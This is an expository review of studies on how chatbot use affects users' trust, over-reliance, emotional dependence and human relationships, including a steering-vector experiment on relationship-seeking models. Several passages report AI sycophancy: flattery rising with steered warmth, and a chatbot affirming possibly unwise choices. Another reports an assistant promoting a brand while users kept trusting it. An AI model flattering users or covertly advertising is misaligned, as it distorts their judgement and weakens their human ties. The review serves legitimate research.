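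The memory group's calibration would have improved if it accepted more sound suggestions but no more impossible ones. But the margin of error for impossible suggestions runs from about 0.3 fewer accepted to 0.5 more, so the group may have become more willing to accept both kinds.

The task has other weaknesses. Participants did it only once, so it can't show whether over-reliance grew over the five days. It is also easier for most people to see that a paperclip won't slice bread than to be sure that advice about a marriage is wrong. The scoring is debatable too, because Akbulut and colleagues counted "replacement for compass needle" as impossible, though a magnetised paperclip works reasonably well as one.

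People also act on trust when they tell a chatbot something personal. A language model counted the separate feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. From the first day to the fifth, the average count rose by about 0.6 in the unpersonalised group and about 1.0 in the memory group. Across all sessions, the average was 3.04 in the unpersonalised group and 3.34 in the memory group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant after correction (p = 0.052). The extra disclosures in the memory group were mainly opinions and personal experiences.

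However, the memory group did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. Akbulut and colleagues think people may share more, without noticing, with a chatbot that remembers them. A simpler explanation may be that people usually answer when a chatbot asks a follow-up question, such as how yesterday's talk with their sister went. In either case, a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in how much people shared.

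Before and after the five days, participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking various advisers about personal matters. At the end, they were most comfortable with the chatbot. After adjustment for comfort at the start, friends scored 0.62 points lower than the chatbot, experts such as therapists 0.66 lower, and acquaintances 1.26 lower. These figures compare advisers at the end of the study, so they don't measure how comfort with each one changed during it.

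Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the unpersonalised and memory groups, while comfort with friends and experts held steady in the profile group. By the end, the profile group was 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the unpersonalised group and 0.25 points more comfortable with friends, though the difference for friends was not quite statistically significant. The researchers tentatively suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend.

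As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, every group used a chatbot, so something other than the chatbot may have caused the fall. Five days of thinking about strained relationships might make anyone less keen to raise them with a friend. For the same reason, the chatbot may not explain why participants came to find it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI (up 0.74 points) and to have friendships with it (up 0.47).

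### Users who become more critical

Participants in the DeepMind trial had to talk to the chatbot every day. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026), 27 young Swedes and Norwegians could use My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, as they liked for four weeks in 2024. They answered open questions after one week, midway and at the end, and 25 completed all three rounds.

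Participants' trust changed in different ways. Some found My AI more natural to talk to after a month and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed errors, advertising or how little they knew about what Snapchat did with their data. Several said they would stop using it after the study, and none described a strong bond with it.

Many participants also relied on the chatbot more for some tasks than for others. One made "a banger carbonara" from its instructions, while another would use it only for ideas because he couldn't verify its answers. Participants who expected a social chatbot forgave more of its imprecision than those who treated it as a search engine, who were often disappointed. A single trust score would hide the differences between tasks, because the same person can reasonably trust a chatbot about cooking and distrust it about chemistry.

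Concern about data led many users to limit what they told My AI, while disclosures in the DeepMind trial increased. This difference isn't surprising, because the DeepMind participants were in a paid study that set them personal topics, while the My AI users were talking to a commercial product that sent some of them adverts. Landerberg and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and repeatedly asked them about privacy and risk, which may have made them warier. They also did not measure My AI's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the critics' or the enthusiasts' level of trust better matched it.

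A study of usability evaluators, who look for faults in the design of apps and websites, comes closer to answering that. For *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (2026), Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues asked 12 evaluators to analyse videos of people struggling with unfamiliar products. Each evaluator did five sessions over three weeks, more than six hours in all. In every session they analysed one video alone and one with each of two assistants, known only as Version A and Version B. Both assistants ran on GPT-4 models, but the researchers prompted one to act as a novice and the other as an expert. Judged against the researchers' own list of faults, 80% of the novice's suggestions and 93% of the expert's were correct.

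In the first session, the evaluators rated the two assistants as almost equally expert. From the second session on, they rated the novice assistant lower. Anyone who ran only one session would have concluded that a large difference in quality didn't matter to users.

Trust in both assistants fell in the second session and recovered from the third onward. One evaluator said she was impressed at first, became more critical after noticing mistakes, and then learned what to expect. The share of suggestions that evaluators ignored rose from 8.0% in the first session to 16.2% in the second, and was 17.8% in the fourth. The share they accepted did not change significantly, even as trust fell and recovered.

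Over the whole study, evaluators ignored 19.7% of the novice's suggestions and 6.3% of the expert's. These rates are close to the shares that were incorrect, 20% and 7%, but that doesn't prove that the suggestions they ignored were the incorrect ones.

The evaluators also seemed to check less as time went on. From the third session, some stopped pausing the video and instead accepted or edited suggestions as they appeared. By the fifth session, about two-thirds were doing this. One said she always checked the novice's suggestions but no longer double-checked the expert's. Checking less saves time and is a sensible response to a better assistant, but it makes the expert's remaining errors harder to catch.

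Evaluators still found more problems with help. They averaged 5.5 per video working alone, 6.6 with the novice and 8.2 with the expert. Twelve people are too few to show how common any of these habits are, and all of them knew how to judge the work themselves, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a tax form.

### Early and late mistakes

Much of what researchers know about trust after an algorithm makes a mistake comes from experiments in which people use its advice to make a series of similar decisions. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had 208 people judge 14 legal cases, first alone and then after seeing the algorithm's advice. The algorithm made its errors either early or late in the series. Self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

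Another paper, *When Algorithms Err* (2023), reports two experiments with a partly different result. An early error caused a large and lasting drop in people's reliance on a predictive algorithm, while a late error caused a smaller, temporary one. When people had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference. Chatbot users have a lot of control, since they can rephrase a question, argue with the answer or use only part of it. Timing may therefore matter less in conversation than in these experiments.

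Forgiving a late error can be good calibration, because one wrong answer is less reason for wariness after 99 right answers than after only one. This reasoning fails if the system has changed or the user has moved to a subject it handles badly. For example, a long record of good recipes is poor evidence that a system will be right about drug interactions. People do not always notice such a change. In an experiment by Peters and Scharlau (2025), self-reported trust rose after the AI's advice had become worse.

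People do notice differences in quality under some conditions. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted and relied on advice more when it came from a more accurate model. Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across her studies, trust and reliance changed differently over time. First experiences could anchor people's behaviour and lead them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which Kahr notes may not always be appropriate.

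The longest-running case in de Jong's (2026) thesis, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, involved logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. De Jong reports that they came to trust the system while recognising its imperfections, and that transparency and consistency mattered to them as well as performance. Planners, however, know their field well. De Jong also notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions still uses single sessions.

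Repeated use can also make reliance harder to measure. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes an experiment on credit decisions in which people made an estimate, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their estimate. Over three sessions and 30 rounds, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions and became more accurate. Researchers often measure reliance by how far people move from their first answer towards the advice. If the first answer is already close to the advice, people have little to revise, so measured reliance can fall even as the AI's influence grows.

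### Trust and a lemonade brand

Trust also matters because a trusted chatbot may be better at changing people's minds. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues tested this in *Persuasion at First Sight?* (2024). Over 15 weekdays, a text-only assistant suggested recipes to 242 people in the Netherlands, made some small talk and remembered their dietary preferences. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a drink from Belvoir, a little-known lemonade brand, and participants rated their trust in the assistant and their opinion of the brand.

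Average trust hardly changed, at 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale. People who used the assistant more often did not come to trust it more, but nearly everyone used it almost every day, so there was little variation in use to analyse. The researchers first measured trust on day five, so they may have missed an early rise or fall.

Opinions of the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. Ischen and colleagues then compared each person with their own average, which removes lasting differences between people, such as how trusting they generally are. People whose trust was above their own average on day 10 tended to have a better opinion of the brand on day 15, with a standardised effect of 0.34. This link did not appear between days 5 and 10, and trust never predicted later intentions to buy the lemonade.

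This suggests, but does not prove, that trust can carry over to what an assistant recommends. Nobody randomly assigned people to trust the assistant more, and only one of several possible links was significant. Opinions of Belvoir may also have improved because the name became familiar. Still, the trust questionnaire included the statement that the assistant "provides unbiased recipe-related recommendations", and overall trust held steady while the assistant promoted a drink. Users who trust an assistant's recipes do not necessarily become more suspicious when it starts to advertise.

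### When trust rises, levels off or becomes better calibrated

Trust is most likely to rise over the first few sessions when the conversations go smoothly and users can't easily find out when the advice is wrong. Relationship advice fits that description well. Trust can level off once people know what to expect, as it did among the usability evaluators after the third session. Trust was also stable in the recipe experiment, though the experiment may have missed the first few days.

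People need more than time to calibrate their trust better. The usability evaluators had the skill to recognise mistakes, saw them soon after they happened and could compare a weaker assistant with a stronger one. But they learned which assistant to trust more, which is easier than learning which of its answers to doubt. A person who consults one chatbot about private matters usually has none of these advantages, and a long run of apparently good answers can make the next error easier to overlook.

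It is still unclear whether overtrust grows with use in personal conversations, because the DeepMind trial tested reliance only on the last day and the My AI study did not test it. A study could settle the question by giving new users a mix of right and wrong advice, repeating the test with equally difficult items several months later, and comparing their acceptance gap with that of people who had not used the chatbot in between.

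## Measuring emotional dependence on a chatbot

Frequent use is only an amount of time, and it doesn't show what a person feels about the chatbot or whether they could stop. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening may be learning Portuguese. Attachment is a feeling of closeness. A retired man may be fond of his chatbot yet go on holiday without it. He would be emotionally dependent if he needed it to settle after a bad day. Problematic use is use that people can't control or that harms them, and it can occur without any affection for the chatbot. For example, a student may promise herself every night to stop at twelve and still be typing at three.

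| | What researchers can measure | What may mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Minutes and sessions in usage records | Long sessions may be work or study |
| Attachment | Ratings of closeness, or of feeling attached | People also feel attached to a favourite mug |
| Emotional dependence | Distress when access ends, repeated requests for comfort | Most people are a little sad to lose something they like |
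| Problematic use | Failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, neglected schoolwork | The trouble may have come before the chatbot |

### What the questionnaires ask

Scales differ in how clearly they separate emotional ties from dependence. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a scale of emotional ties to AI. Some of its statements describe feeling sad and anxious for fear of losing the connection, which is close to dependence. Another describes regarding the AI as an emotional companion, but a person could agree with that and still get by well without the AI.

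The LLM-D12 questionnaire measures dependence on a language model for tasks and decisions in one part and "relationship dependency" in another. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) gives the wording of the statements people rate in the relationship part, such as "I share details about my private life with it" and "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Neither statement mentions distress or trouble stopping, so a contented user could score highly on both.

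Other researchers borrow from the study of addiction. As Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, explain, the psychologist Mark Griffiths's model of behavioural addiction has six signs:

- salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance: they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal: they feel bad when it stops
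- conflict: it damages their relationships or goals
- relapse: they try to quit and fail

People who consider themselves dependent don't necessarily agree with the items on these scales. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that those who called themselves dependent on AI disagreed with the items on average. They scored 2.5 out of 5 on "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", while the others scored 1. The item separates the two groups, but counting only people who agreed with it would miss many who say they are dependent.

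### How a steering vector sets the dose

Researchers can vary how strongly a chatbot encourages a relationship and see how people respond, rather than asking existing users how attached they are. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

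A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces a word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. This changes the model's replies in one respect and leaves them much the same in others. Kirk and colleagues proceeded in four steps.

1. They had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each with two possible replies. One sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing feelings or claiming to have lived through something similar. The other was formal and kept its distance.
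2. They trained a vector, *v*, for one layer of the model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding *v* made the relationship-seeking reply more probable, and subtracting it made the distant one more probable. The model itself stayed the same.
3. In each conversation, they multiplied *v* by a chosen number, λ, before adding it, so that new activation = original activation + λ*v*. At λ = +1 the model gets the full vector, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 they subtract the full vector.
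4. They tested the result on 297 people. As λ rose, people found the model warmer in fairly even steps, and its replies remained coherent.

Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes one simpler way to find such a direction, which is to take the difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and its activations when it doesn't.

Because λ is a number, researchers can vary warmth like the dose of a drug and see whether an outcome keeps rising, levels off or turns down as the dose increases. A trial with one warm and one cold chatbot can't show that. Written instructions are a less reliable way to set the dose. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, each unit of λ raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, while equivalent instructions raised GPT-4o's by 0.78. Users can also override a model's instructions during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different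 style halfway through, the scores of instructed models shifted by about four points, compared with less than 0.25 for the steered model.

Raising λ increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much, as well as warmth. In tests over a slightly wider range than the trial used, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some of the effects of a "relationship-seeking" model may therefore come from sycophancy.

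### Four weeks of short conversations

In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up for the main trial, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants were asked to talk to the steered model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks; 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and were surveyed again about a month later.

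Within each study, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to conversations about emotional matters or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory. They did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, so differences between the two studies' results could reflect differences in who joined each one, even though everyone came from the same recruitment pool. People who were sadder about conversations ending were more likely to want AI companionship in future, but this is only a correlation.

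### Liking less and wanting more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two normally go together, but they can separate, as in a smoker who craves cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for an early form of this separation in people's ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

After every conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking models (positive λ) 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones (negative λ). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two kinds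 of model at any stage.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants reported each week by rating the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". It averaged 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It also rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups. The rise was slightly faster at higher doses, which widened the gap between λ = −1 and λ = +1 by about 1.2 points a week. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, particularly at higher doses.

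Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, so it was less gradual than a weekly average suggests. The measure of distress was also limited, because it relied on agreement with a single statement about feeling sad, which is milder than the word "distress" implies. Still, people who had used the relationship-seeking models were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no clear effect of this kind a month later.

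To get beyond ratings, the researchers ended by telling participants that the servers would shut down and offering them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Participants received a fixed payment, so those who stayed to say goodbye spent extra time without earning more. In the month-long study, 44% said goodbye. They had reported far more separation distress than those who left at once, averaging 65.6 against 35.9, which suggests that the choice measured something about attachment.

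Politeness may explain part of the 44%, since people often say goodbye to someone they have only just met. In a non-randomised comparison, the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-conversation study. Among the randomised groups in the month-long study, people with relationship-seeking models were not clearly more likely overall to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, because farewells were also common at the coldest setting. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the other settings.

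Most of these effects peaked at λ = +0.5. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most engaging, produced the most attachment and most increased the desire for future companionship, while the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this reaction to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. The study tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could be somewhat lower or higher than +0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models and estimated that the typical one released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = +0.28. Making such a model slightly warmer might therefore increase attachment, but making it much warmer might not.

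People who discussed emotional matters reported relying on the model more than those who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. Giving the model memory made little difference to attachment, though participants clearly noticed it. Even people whose model had no memory thought the relationship-seeking versions remembered more about them.

Relationship-seeking models also changed how people saw the AI. Users placed them 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although on average they still saw them as tools. After a month, users were also more inclined to say that AI seems conscious (by 11.0 points) and that it really is conscious (by 4.9 points).

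### The number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, because an average can hide people who react differently.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. The grouping depends only on the direction of change, so someone whose liking for the model fell slightly and whose sadness at losing it grew slightly is in the same group as someone who was miserable to lose it. The figure also covers all the doses, so it isn't the share of people affected by a relationship-seeking model.

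For that, the researchers used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected than would have been otherwise:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the unexposed)

Relationship-seeking models led to about one more person with the pattern for every 23 people than relationship-avoiding models did, or about 4.3 more per 100. Based on the paper's other figures, the pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking models, compared with 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. Most people with the pattern would therefore have shown it with a relationship-avoiding model too.

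The number needed to harm falls to 11, meaning a larger effect, when the two groups differ in both model and topic. One group discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, and the other discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding model. A figure of 11 means about nine more people per 100, a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. Each difference on its own had a number needed to harm of 23, or one more person in every 23. Added together, the two would affect about 8.7 more people per 100, or one in 11.5. The figure of 11 is therefore about what one would expect if the two effects add up without either making the other worse.

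The estimate of 23 is fairly uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase, and the result (p = 0.025) would just about reach the usual threshold in a two-sided test. A conventional 95% confidence interval would run from almost no extra people harmed to about nine per 100. The comparison was with a deliberately cold model, so the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer could be smaller. "Harm" here means only the pattern of wanting more and liking less, not a diagnosis.

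### No improvement in emotional or social health

If people come to want a chatbot more and it does them good, there may be nothing to worry about. So Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health.

Relationship-seeking models did not improve emotional or social health more than relationship-avoiding ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to +0.05, and the difference in social health was 0.04, which could easily be chance. This null result is convincing because a trial this large would probably have detected even a small effect. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this effect shrank over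 the month.

However, it compares warm models with cold ones. The only evidence on whether a month with any chatbot improves health comes from a non-randomised comparison with the single-conversation study. In that comparison, people who had discussed emotional matters for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the model once, and those who had debated politics for a month had slightly better emotional health. Within the month-long study, where the topics were randomised, the emotional group ended 0.06 standard deviations below the political group, a very small difference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something more useful rather than do harm.

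### Attachment can grow without dependence

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), a five-week study at Microsoft, measured attachment and dependence separately, with different results. The researchers asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. They balanced the groups on gender, earlier use of AI and mental health conditions.

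Ratings of attachment rose by an average of 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group. The difference was 33 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from 2 to 64 points, and attachment was one of 20 outcomes. Percentages also exaggerate small changes at the bottom of a scale, since moving from 1 to 2 out of 5 counts as a 100% rise. On average, participants still disagreed that they were attached, though 40% of the active group agreed by the end. One user reported crying when saying goodbye to ChatGPT.

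In Chandra and colleagues' study, the dependence scale covered over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. Scores rose by about 9% in the active group and 10% in the comparison group, so there was no sign that emotional conversations had caused the increase. Withdrawal rose significantly in the active group, by 18%, but also rose by 16% in the comparison group. At the end, about 15% of each group had at least one of the five symptoms. A study of 149 people could have missed a modest effect, and this one lost a quarter of those who started.

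Something similar happened among people who already had a companion chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI about their companions. They then asked some of these users to talk to a plain new chatbot once a week, and 110 completed the first session. The new chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, with short instructions to listen and respond, and could draw on earlier sessions.

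| Own companion's rating minus the new chatbot's, on a 7-point scale | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Tolerance (an urge to use it more and more) | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Withdrawal (expecting to be troubled without it) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

People were at first less attached to the new chatbot than to their own companion, and the gap widened in the second week. It then narrowed, and by the third week it was no longer significant. The difference in withdrawal lasted into the fourth week, when people still expected to miss their own companion considerably more. Four conversations may be enough for people to feel attached to a chatbot but not to need it.

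Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop quickly, even with a generic chatbot. That may be true only of people who already have a chatbot companion, as everyone in the study did. From the first session, participants' feelings about that companion strongly predicted their feelings about the new one, so they may have carried over a habit instead of forming a new bond. Only 84 people were left by the fourth week, so dropout may explain some of the recovery in attachment.

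Neither study can show whether attachment later turns into dependence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that it can, even for people who were not looking for a companion. Someone asks a chatbot for help with an email, mentions being upset, gets an unexpectedly kind reply and comes back for more. The paper's most direct evidence is the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial, which had no group without a chatbot, so the argument is still largely a hypothesis. Experiments lasting four or five weeks are probably too short to test it, and the year-long survey in *Living with AI Companions* did not assign anyone to use a chatbot.

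### Signs of over-reliance in transcripts and posts

Some researchers look for dependence in what people write to their chatbots. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding histories that were purely role-play. The donors came from Hwang and colleagues' survey, so the two papers' samples overlap.

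The researchers listed 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance and, separately, 35 harms, such as distress or lost confidence. Three to five people read each chat history. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in the histories of 12 people (10.5%).

The figure of 63.2% is easy to misread. The two most common behaviours, telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion, are signs of closeness and together made up 62% of all instances. The behaviours nearest to loss of control or isolation were rare. Saying that one no longer needed to talk to other people appeared five times, and compulsively returning to the chatbot appeared once. Five histories contained 61% of the messages with any of the behaviours. The list of harms also partly overlaps with the list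 of behaviours, because it includes dependency and attachment.

Some of the harms came from disappointed expectations. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked for his name. Another user came to feel that the chatbot no longer cared whether she returned. Transcripts can capture moments like these, which a monthly questionnaire would probably miss.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up performed satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours. None did for the two rarest, compulsive return and no longer needing other people, which are arguably among the most worrying. The test was also easier than real use, because one in five of its examples showed the behaviour being tested. If a detector caught 90% of messages that show emotional dependence and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 82%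 of its flags would be right in the test, but only about 20% would be right in the full set of chats, where about 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence.

Evidence about teenagers comes mainly from Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people for a chatbot they used almost daily. One woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Some knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about leaving it or about pursuing a person at school. Namvarpour and colleagues observe that users recognised dependence more by what the chatbot had displaced than by how often they used it.

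An earlier study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), applied the six signs of addiction to posts about Character.AI. Conflict was the most common sign, and often meant that teenagers wanted to keep using the chatbot but felt guilty about it. In 40 posts (12.6%), teenagers put the chatbot ahead of everything else, and in 16 (5%) they had given up hobbies.

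These posts show what dependence can be like, but not how many teenagers experience it. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, so all three were bound to be common in the posts they found. They also didn't verify anyone's age, but used a language model to judge from the text whether the writer was probably between 13 and 17.

### When closeness is not an illness

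On several of the scales, a user can score highly for salience or relationship dependency because a chatbot matters to them, even if it has done them no harm. Hardly anyone would call it an addiction when people think constantly about a new partner, tell them secrets and are miserable when that partner leaves, so it seems unfair to count the same feelings as symptoms when they concern a chatbot.

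Nguyen and colleagues accept much of this, and hold that attachment to an AI or affection for it can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy. They use the term over-reliance only when reliance becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it weakens the person's own judgment, and they record harm separately. The Microsoft study supports distinguishing attachment from dependence, since attachment rose there without extra dependence. A survey described by Fabes and colleagues linked attachment both to greater well-being and to a less clear sense of self, so attachment alone is a poor guide to whether someone is better or worse off.

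Agarwal and colleagues used language models to analyse 248,830 Reddit posts by the role a chatbot played. Chatbots in the role of romantic partner were often associated with strong attachment, but users reported disruption to their lives more often with chatbots in the role of coach or guardian. These findings are inferred from posts, and people who need a coach may already have had disrupted lives.

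Distress is harder to classify than loss of control. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Such grief may be as normal as grief for a friend, but a company closing a service still has reason to prepare its users for it. Repeatedly failing to cut down on use, or giving up sleep and friends to keep talking, is better evidence of a problem than sadness at saying goodbye. Kirk and colleagues' four profiles include neither of these signs, so the 23% may include many people who could have stopped fairly easily.

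## Measuring effects on users' relationships with other people

Someone can grow attached to a chatbot and still see her friends as often as before. She may even see them more often, if the chatbot helps her work out how to apologise to one of them. According to the supplement account, talking to a chatbot adds to a person's human contact or makes it easier, while according to the displacement account, it replaces that contact.

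Chatbots could displace human relationships in several ways. A user may spend time with a chatbot that they would otherwise have spent with a friend. They may also ask it a question they would otherwise have asked a colleague, which may save time but removes a short conversation. Or they may see the same people just as often but find them less patient and understanding than the chatbot. A study that counts only hours spent with friends would miss this last change.

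Lonely people should use chatbots more under both accounts, so finding that they do doesn't help us tell which is right. Loneliness scores aren't enough either, because a chatbot could make someone feel less lonely while replacing their friends. The best test is to randomly give people a chatbot or take one away, then measure their contact with other people. If chatbots displace that contact, it should rise when people's chatbots are taken away.

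A comparison group matters because contact between people was already falling before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which daily speech fell by an estimated 338 words each year from 2005 to 2019.

### What people did in two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for either fourteen days or one day. Although only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, the frequency of in-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, and the sense of having people to turn to rose by 0.10 standard deviations more.

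In daily reports, the two-week group also had more social interactions, and the difference widened over the two weeks. Time spent working did not clearly change. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group.

These results suggest that chatbot use displaces socialising, even when people hardly use the chatbot for company. Participants' accounts suggest how this might happen. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot, but only 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to people in this way, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Others said they had more free time because they spent less time on a device. Experiments in which people gave up social media have also found more offline socialising, so part of the effect may come from giving up any absorbing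 app.

Chatbots can also lead people to have conversations with each other that might not have happened otherwise. In another experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This result is compatible with the earlier experiment, which tested the loss of AI for all purposes rather than a single use that encouraged contact with another person.

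### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how people see those close to them. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. They used GPT-4o to make both a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed the user's views, and a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies added a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning.

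In the first of three initial short studies, people said they wanted emotional support and validation far more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt they got more emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73) than people who used the neutral one, but not more useful information. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked it through enough (d = 0.26).

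The main study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics chosen from a list. Each topic involved something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots did not retain information between sessions. About 84% of people with a chatbot completed every session.

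| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, out of 7 | 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (d = −0.03) |
| Preference for close friends and family over AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points weaker (d = 0.19) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (d = −0.08) |
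| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 (d = 0.25) |

People with the sycophantic chatbot saw others just as much but enjoyed it slightly less. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. The difference may be even smaller in ordinary use, because they chose topics on which unwarranted agreement was especially likely to matter. The change in advice preferences appeared early and lasted, which is weak evidence that it would keep growing over a year.

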